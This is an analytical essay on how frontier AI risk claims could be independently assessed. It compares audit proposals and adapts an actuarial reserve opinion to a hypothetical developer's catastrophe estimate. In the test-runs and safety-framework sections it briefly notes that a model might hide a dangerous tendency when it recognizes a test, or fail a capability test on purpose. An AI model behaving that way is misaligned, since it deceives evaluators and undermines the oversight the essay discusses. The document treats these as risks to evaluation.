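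Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved, especially in tests that require access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could review governance and security, and run simpler tests that only require questioning the model. Under ARI's proposal, by contrast, private verifiers could eventually run sensitive biological tests but could never decide whether a framework was adequate.

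Stein and colleagues estimate that government auditing on this scale would take hundreds of employees in a country like the United States. For comparison, they estimate that the US has about 1,800 staff in equivalent roles for aviation and 1,200 for medical devices.

The comparison shows who audits each industry, but the researchers did not measure how well the audits work. Governments may audit aircraft for historical or political reasons as well as practical ones. The case for having public bodies test dangerous models is still strong, because a leak could be very harmful and a private assessor may depend on the developer for future work.

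### Would AI assessors need a new profession?

Private assessors would need qualifications that regulators could trust. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) studied the question in *Going pro?*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two technology policy organizations. Between November 2024 and February 2025, they interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, including algorithm auditors, people who test AI models, and staff of standards and training bodies.

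Nearly all the interviewees favored some form of certification, which shows that a person is competent, or accreditation, which does the same for an organization. They agreed that the work requires technical, legal and risk management knowledge, but thought one person was unlikely to have deep knowledge of all three. They disagreed about who should certify assessors, and many suggested their own organization.

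Interviewees also saw ways certification could fail. The skills may change too quickly, since one practitioner thought methods for testing AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Experienced assessors may not bother to get certified, and a certificate could then suggest inexperience. American actuaries' credentials gained value partly because states accepted them as a qualification for signing insurers' statements, and AI regulators could accept assessors' certificates in a similar way.

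Another danger is that assessors will check only whether a procedure exists. One auditor complained that a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, with either very little work or an enormous amount.

Groves and colleagues conclude that practitioners must first agree on the scope of the work, the skills it requires and its core practices. They recommend separate certification tracks for different specialties, standards suited to particular AI systems, and shared professional norms such as codes of conduct. Certification would also need a way to punish malpractice, which two interviewees thought regulators could provide. Interviewees expected regulation and customer demand to do more to create a profession than assessors' personal ethics.

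Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these views are, and several interviewees sell audits or training. But even this small group, which mostly favors certification, disagrees about who should provide it, so a regulator will probably have to decide.

Brown (2026), one of the interviewees and the chief executive of the auditing company BABL AI, thinks much of the structure already exists. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* recommends ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking claims other than past financial results. The assessor must be independent and competent, and must compare the claim with suitable criteria. She can give "reasonable assurance", which is a positive opinion on the claim, or "limited assurance", which states only whether she noticed anything that suggests the claim is materially wrong.

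The European Commission used ISAE 3000 as a benchmark when it wrote the rules for auditing large online platforms. According to Brown, auditors could check whether platforms had followed their procedures, but mostly lacked criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved.

This claim is narrower than saying that accountants' standards are enough for AI. An assessor could use ISAE 3000 to check a measured refusal rate, but no established criteria exist for judging an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. BABL AI sells audits and certifies auditors, and it lobbied for the Commission's approach, so it has a stake in the issue. Still, Brown is right that AI policymakers don't need to invent new rules on independence and reporting.

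### The industry's position

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the leading AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would leave developers with much more control. They would decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them. An assessor might check the company's tests, run different ones, or supply expertise the company lacks.

The most useful option for risk estimates is what the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review, in which an assessor follows the developer's reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. The assessor might notice, for example, that the developer treated its failure to find a dangerous ability as proof that the model lacked it. The EU's code requires outside testing of models but not this kind of review, and the forum lets developers decide whether to have one.

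Microsoft, a founding member of the forum, now goes much further. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside companies' own evaluations and assessments by qualified outsiders. The executive summary does not say who would pay the outsiders, who could remove them, who would be liable for their mistakes, or whether their duties would fall on individuals or firms. Microsoft also wants governments to build on standards already emerging in the industry, which could give developers considerable influence over what the tests measure.

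### Who pays and removes the assessor?

An assessor has a reason to be lenient if the developer it assesses pays it and can hire a different one next year. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. They say fees must not depend on the findings, but they recognize that an auditor may still soften a report in the hope of future work.

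Brundage and colleagues also want to limit how much of an auditor's revenue comes from one client. Other professions typically become concerned at 10 or 15 percent. With a 15 percent limit, an auditor would need at least seven clients. If only five companies built frontier models, an auditor that worked only for them and was paid the same by each would get 20 percent of its revenue from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher, and call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors.

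ARI makes a more specific proposal, in which developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, and the regulator would pay the verifiers. The proposal would also cap the revenue a verifier can earn from any one developer and require verifiers to rotate. But when a developer chooses its verifier, it still decides which firm gets the money, so the government's power to assign a second verifier may matter more than the fund.

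| Proposal | Who pays? | Who can remove the assessor? | Who is liable? | Person or firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Often the developer, but they want alternatives | An oversight body could revoke credentials | Auditors for leaks; they want clear rules on other liability | Mainly firms, though lead auditors might sign |
| ARI | Developers, through the regulator's fund | Only the regulator can withdraw accreditation | Verifiers, with possible limited protection at first | Firms; each developer also names a responsible officer |
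| Groves and colleagues | Often the client; they suggest subsidies for small companies | No settled answer; interviewees suggested regulators or a national accreditation body | No specific rule | Both |
| Stein and colleagues | Taxpayers and industry | Public bodies would accredit and oversee private auditors | Unspecified "consequences for failure" | Mainly public bodies and firms |
| Brown | Whoever commissions the work | The client can hire someone else; professional bodies can discipline members | Depends on contracts and national law | Both |
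| Frontier Model Forum | No set model; it calls for sustainable funding | The developer decides whom to engage | No rule | No formal duties on either |

Insurance regulators require a company that replaces its actuary to report any disagreement with the old one, and none of the removal rules in the table quite matches this. ARI's blueprint has no such requirement for a developer that changes verifiers. Under mandatory rotation, a developer could also wait for an unwelcome verifier's term to end.

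### Liability and personal duties

ARI would link a verifier's liability to how much the public relies on its work. As long as government examiners also covered the same risk area, verifiers might get limited protection from lawsuits, which could attract more firms. That protection would shrink once private verifiers did most of the work. Suppose a verifier carelessly fails to notice that a developer never ran its biological tests. In the second phase, government examiners might catch the mistake, but in the third, there may be only one other verifier who could. A favorable examination would never protect the developer from liability.

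Lawsuits have limited value against small firms, however. A verifier with $20 million in assets could not pay for a $1 billion disaster. A person who could lose her career might have a stronger reason to be careful than a firm that could close and reopen under another name.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors may need to sign their findings, citing evidence that signatures have improved financial audits. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer. Other members of the team could own shares if they disclosed them, since excluding every expert who owns shares might leave too few. Brown notes that the accountants' system already has separate rules for firms and individuals. But an assessor who adopts ISAE 3000 without joining an accountancy body may not be subject to its disciplinary system.

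The proposals are modeled mainly on financial auditing, not actuarial practice. Brundage and colleagues also draw on food safety, aviation and computer security testing, and ARI on the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks. None of the nine regimes that Stein and colleagues compared is actuarial.

Auditors check other people's claims, while actuarial standards also bind the person who makes the estimate. A US insurer normally has both an outside auditor for its accounts and an actuary for its reserves. An AI developer could undergo a thorough audit even if the employee who put the chance of a disaster at one in 10,000 wasn't bound by any professional standards.

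## Filling in an actuarial opinion for a frontier AI model

An honest signer could complete most of a reserve opinion for a frontier AI model today, but could not support its central probability. In a hypothetical filing, a developer called Northfield tells a regulator that its newest model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of materially contributing, in 2027, to a single incident that kills at least 50 people. Northfield's best estimate is 1 in 20,000, the sum of 2 in 100,000 for cyberattacks, 2 in 100,000 for biological weapons and 1 in 100,000 for loss of control. Its board appoints an outside assessor to give an opinion on the claim.

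She starts from NAIC's form for loss reserves and puts Northfield's probability where the dollar amount would go.

| Item | Her entry | Can she complete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Name, employer, "consultant", date of appointment | Yes |
| Qualification | Six years of testing AI models; no recognized credential | Needs a new rule |
| Scope | Model version, tools, safeguards, users, calendar year 2027 | Yes |
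| Data relied on | Test results from Northfield's head of testing; she checked a sample | Yes, but reconciling them needs a new rule |
| Accepted standards | None exist | Needs a new rule |
| Range of reasonable estimates | None that she can defend | No |
| Type of opinion | No opinion (N) | Yes |
| Materiality standard | An error by a factor of two | Needs a new rule |
| Significant risk of a material error? | Yes | Yes |
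| Surplus | Blank | No |
| Changes since the last report | New model, new tools, revised estimate | Yes, but needs a rule on which old evidence still counts |

### Signer, scope and data

The NAIC's form has letter codes for three actuarial designations, for people approved by a committee of the American Academy of Actuaries, and for "other". Every AI assessor would currently fall under "other". Insurance commissioners can approve someone who lacks the usual qualifications, and an AI regulator could do the same, case by case, until a recognized credential exists.

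Defining the scope takes more care than it does for an insurer. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for evaluating AI systems, points out that a decision to deploy concerns a whole configured system, made up of the model and its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. The same model may pose little risk in a chat window and much more with access to a power company's network. The assessor should therefore list each configuration her opinion covers, including those that only Northfield's staff use.

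The person signing the opinion can name who gave her the test results, as an actuary does. But an actuary also reconciles the data with the insurer's annual statement, and AI developers file nothing similar. If the developer, Northfield, ran 40 tests and gave her 35 of them, she would have no official list showing the other five. A regulator could create one by requiring developers to register each test before running it.

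The assessor would have to delete the form's sentence about accepted actuarial standards.

### Materiality, surplus and changes

A factor of two is a sensible materiality standard, because doubling Northfield's estimate would bring it up to the limit in the company's claim. Signers state the materiality standard in dollars on NAIC's form, so a regulator would need to decide how they should express an error in a probability. A legal limit on risk would also help, because without one the assessor can measure the error only against a limit that Northfield chose for itself.

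The surplus line is blank because Northfield, unlike an insurer, doesn't back its estimate with money. When an insurer's claims cost $10 million more than it expected, the money comes out of its surplus and policyholders still get paid, so managers know that a low estimate will eventually cost the company. Northfield sets nothing aside when it writes "1 in 20,000", and it would still set nothing aside if it wrote "1 in 2,000".

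A regulator could make developers hold capital or buy insurance. If compensation were $10 million per death, a large developer could afford the $500 million owed for 50 deaths, but not the $1 trillion owed for an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. Capital or insurance would make an incident less likely only by giving the developer a reason to be careful.

The last item is what has changed since the previous report. The report behind a reserve opinion must include an exhibit comparing the actuary's estimates with those in her previous report, and must discuss any material change. This comparison works because many of last year's claims are still open, whereas Northfield may have replaced last year's model entirely.

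Like Brundage and colleagues, Srivastava wants findings to lapse when the system changes, but would track each piece of evidence separately and give it an expiry date. If Northfield loosened a filter, its tests of the filter would lapse, but its tests of the model's knowledge of virology might still count. If Northfield retrained the model, nearly all the evidence would lapse. Srivastava says nobody has yet tested whether this improves decisions. Tracking evidence this way would at least stop a developer from presenting last year's results as evidence about this year's model.

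Frequent replacement also means that errors may never be discovered. Northfield will probably retire its model within a few years, and even if the true chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 100 a year, most likely none will have happened by then.

### Thirty thousand years without a catastrophe

The most direct support for Northfield's claim would be a long record without a catastrophe. Medical researchers have a formula for this situation, in which *n* patients take a treatment and none of them suffers a particular harm. According to *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, the upper limit *p* on the chance of that harm, at 95 percent confidence, is the value that solves:

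(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The left side is the chance of seeing no harm in *n* patients if each faces a risk of *p*. For Northfield, *n* is the number of years instead of patients. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, a run of 29,956 years without one would happen 5 percent of the time. After such a run, the assessor could say with 95 percent confidence that the yearly chance was below 1 in 10,000.

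Drug safety specialists use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says they use it to meet regulatory requirements when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the rule gives 30,000 years. It fails for very small samples, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Comparable years without a catastrophe | Upper limit on the yearly chance |
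|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Five developers with one model each would need about 6,000 years to build this record, and their models would have to be equally risky throughout. A single catastrophe would raise the total required from 30,000 model-years to about 47,000. A drug company can enroll 3,000 patients at once, but Northfield cannot get 3,000 years of evidence by running 3,000 copies of its model for a year. The copies share the same flaws and face the same criminals, so they are not independent trials.

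The record would also have to be complete. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events does not show that a treatment is harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Attackers rarely disclose which AI model they used. If investigators could trace only half of AI-assisted catastrophes to the right model, 30,000 years without a traced case would support a limit no lower than 2 in 10,000.

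A year without a catastrophe therefore provides very little evidence about the risk, but a catastrophe would provide a lot. Suppose a regulator considers it equally likely that the true yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. A year without one moves the odds to only 1.01 to 1 in favor of the lower figure, while one catastrophe moves them to 100 to 1 in favor of the higher figure. So a regulator that copied NAIC's narrow definition of an error should still require a new estimate after any catastrophe.

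### Why test runs cannot replace years

Northfield could run 30,000 tests in a few days. Srivastava gives the number of trials without a failure needed to conclude that the failure rate is below a given level: 29 for 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100, and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. The statistics are the same as before, but here they put an upper bound on the failure rate per attempt instead of the chance of a disaster per year.

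If people made 200,000 dangerous requests a year and the safeguards failed once in every 10,000, the model would give 20 harmful answers. To estimate the chance of 50 deaths from those answers, the assessor would need to know who received them and what those people could do with them. Srivastava treats these steps separately, multiplying the chance of a failure by the chance that it leads to harm despite the controls and by the average severity of that harm. Trials with no safeguard failures inform only the first factor, and AI risk models rely heavily on experts for the other two.

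The trials may not even settle the first factor, because a model, unlike a hurricane, may behave differently when it recognizes a test. If there is a 5 percent chance that Northfield's model hid a dangerous tendency, and such a model would have a 1 in 100 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, that possibility alone adds 1 in 2,000 to the estimated yearly risk, five times the limit in Northfield's claim. Further tests of the same kind would do little to reduce that figure.

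### The actuaries' 1,082 claims

Actuaries often have some relevant data but not enough. They then take a weighted average of an insurer's own claim rate and a prior rate, such as the average for the industry. They call the weight on the insurer's own data its credibility. Atkinson (2019), in *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions*, explains the most common rule, which gives the insurer's data full weight once it has 1,082 claims. The number comes from four steps:

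1. Suppose an insurer expects *n* claims, all of the same size. If they occur independently and at a steady rate, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, which has a standard deviation of √n.
2. About 90 percent of the time, the actual number will be within 1.645 standard deviations of *n*.
3. The actuary gives the data full weight if this margin is no more than 5 percent of *n*. At the borderline, 1.645√n = 0.05n.
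4. Dividing both sides by 0.05√n gives √n = 32.9, so *n* is about 1,082.

The 90 percent and 5 percent are conventions. Atkinson also mentions a stricter standard, a 98 percent chance of being within 1 percent of the true rate, which would take about 54,000 claims.

With fewer than 1,082 claims, the actuary divides the number of claims by 1,082 and takes the square root to get the weight. An insurer with 270 claims gets a weight of 50 percent. If its own rate is 12 claims per 1,000 policies and the industry's is 10, the actuary uses 11.

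By this rule, a record with no catastrophes would get no weight, and a record with one would get 3 percent. Full weight would require 1,082 catastrophes. Actuaries can convert a number of claims into years of exposure by dividing it by the expected number per year, as Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains. At 1 in 10,000 a year, 1,082 catastrophes would take about 10.8 million years. This is far more than 30,000 years because the actuary wants to know the rate to within 5 percent, while Northfield only has to show that the rate is below a limit.

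All the weight would therefore fall on the prior rate. The classical method treats that rate as fully reliable, which Atkinson calls a potentially large flaw when the rate comes from a different kind of risk. When data are thin, US pension rules prescribe a rate. A plan with fewer than 100 deaths must use the tax authority's mortality table unchanged, although the square-root rule would give 99 deaths a weight of 30 percent. An AI regulator could also prescribe a rate for developers without a record, but it would have to rely on forecasts of AI catastrophes, whereas a mortality table summarizes a great many actual deaths.

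### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers an event similar to the one in Northfield's claim. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the public 35 percent.

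Spread evenly over the period, 62 percent is about 4 percent a year for all AI systems together. If Northfield's model accounted for a tenth of that, the model's share would be about 40 times the limit in Northfield's claim. Northfield could object that many of the forecasters were thinking of military systems or errors in critical infrastructure, which its model may have nothing to do with, but it would then have to show how small the model's share was.

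A forecast for biological weapons poses the same problem. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points is 120 times Northfield's limit. If the experts are right and models have those abilities, Northfield's claim can be true only if its model accounts for less than 1 percent of the increase.

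Forecasts of much larger catastrophes vary more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading AI models estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 percent of humanity. The institute had asked its experts a similar question.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
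| Experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

These are medians, and the individual AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. Their median for the next twelve months was 0.01 percent, which is also Northfield's limit for an incident with only 50 deaths. The institute also cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

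The definition of a catastrophe can matter as much as the choice of forecaster. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But the definition included financial losses above $100 billion and intangible harms such as the collapse of privacy. A signer who borrowed a prior rate would have to check that it referred to the same event as the claim.

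### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They describe three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic:

- **Past cases.** A car insurer can look at accidents among similar drivers. Nothing similar enough to extinction from AI has ever happened.
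- **Theory.** Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones occur. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it.
- **Judgment.** A forecaster can ask people to trust her because her earlier forecasts were good.

Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less.

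A good record cannot show that a forecaster estimates very rare risks accurately either, because ordinary scoring hardly penalizes overestimating them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a probability below 1 percent, so she would report a one-in-a-million risk as 1 in 100. An evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to show with 95 percent confidence that the other forecaster is better.

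Later results from the same tournament support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about track records. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and participants' accuracy on them had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. But the results don't support trusting superforecasters more than AI experts, as Narayanan and Kapoor would. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress more. They had given a 2.3 percent chance to AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the experts had given it 8.6 percent.

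Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on political grounds, that a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and that a guess isn't good enough. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and say that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely.

The best reply came from a reader of the essay, who pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Governments should also want policies that would work well if the risk were high. A decision to allow a model's release depends on a judgment about risk too, even if nobody writes down a number.

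I find the reply convincing as far as it goes, but it does not make the estimates any better.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who use high risk estimates to argue for restrictions. By the same logic, Northfield must show how it arrived at its estimate of 1 in 10,000, because it is using that low estimate to argue for permission.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is weaker for forecasts that people can check soon. They accept forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, and a regulator could ask for more of these. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would be $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. Checking a forecast like this can show within two years whether an assessor's assumptions about criminals are badly wrong, though it cannot validate an estimate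 of a catastrophe.

### Should developers give a number anyway?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, want developers to publish numerical risk estimates even when they are guesses. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five companies' frameworks as of early 2025 and found that none had a process for estimating the total risk.

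They argue that a framework listing known dangers and a safeguard for each one implies that anything missing from the list is safe enough to ignore. Companies also treat a test result as the upper limit of what a model can do, when it is only a lower limit. A model that fails a virology test might still succeed with better tools or further training, or it might have failed on purpose.

Collman and colleagues want each developer to estimate the chance that it has overlooked a dangerous ability, that its tests have missed one, and that its safeguards will fail. They write that good practice is to put a number on uncertainty "even if that number is itself a guess", and to update it as understanding improves. This would expose a gap in Northfield's estimate of 1 in 20,000, which adds up three known dangers and allows nothing for unknown ones.

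The strongest objection is that no method exists for estimating unknown dangers. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, a model cannot provide the probability that it is wrong. If Northfield added 1 in 100,000 for "everything else", the total would look more complete but be no better supported, and officials might take it too seriously.

Collman and colleagues expect such numbers to hold up badly under scrutiny, which is partly why they want them disclosed. Critics can challenge a stated figure such as "1 in 100,000 for everything else" more easily than they can challenge a developer that gives no figure. Collman and colleagues also believe that an honest total would show further development to be reckless, so they are not neutral about the result, but their case for disclosure does not depend on that belief. A regulator can use a guess to find the assumptions that matter most, as long as it does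 not treat the guess as proof that the model is safe enough.

### Reasonable, qualified or no opinion?

The actuarial test of a reasonable reserve would produce an absurd result for Northfield, because the test would be easier to pass the less experts knew about the risk. If the assessor collected experts' estimates and found that they ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 500, Northfield's estimate of 1 in 20,000 would fall within that range, and she would sign a reasonable opinion.

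Insurance mostly avoids this problem because claims data keep the range fairly narrow. For AI, a regulator would need a stricter rule. Northfield claims that the risk is below a limit, so the assessor's whole range of estimates should have to be below that limit. By this test, she could not call the claim reasonable, but she could not call it inadequate either, because some of her estimates are below 1 in 10,000.

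A qualified opinion that set aside the items she cannot estimate would suggest that she had confirmed most of the claim when she had confirmed almost none of it. She would have to set aside biological weapons and loss of control, which make up 60 percent of Northfield's own estimate and could be a much larger share of the true risk. The rest is cyberattacks that kill at least 50 people, and she has hardly any record of those either.

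She should therefore give "no opinion" on the claim as Northfield wrote it. If Northfield claimed only that its safeguards fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts of a specified kind, 2,995 trials without a failure could support a reasonable opinion, provided the model behaved normally during them. A new rule could also allow a conditional opinion, stating that Northfield calculated its figure correctly on the assumption that, say, no more than ten groups a year attempt an attack.

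Actuaries rarely decline to give an opinion on an insurer's reserves, so regulators treat a refusal as a serious warning. If every AI developer received an N, for "no opinion", the letter would not help a regulator tell a careful company from a careless one, but the required explanation would. One assessor might write that the developer gave her everything she asked for, but that nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack. Another might write that the developer withheld its test logs. The second developer can fix this within a week, and a regulator could refuse to consider its filing until it does.
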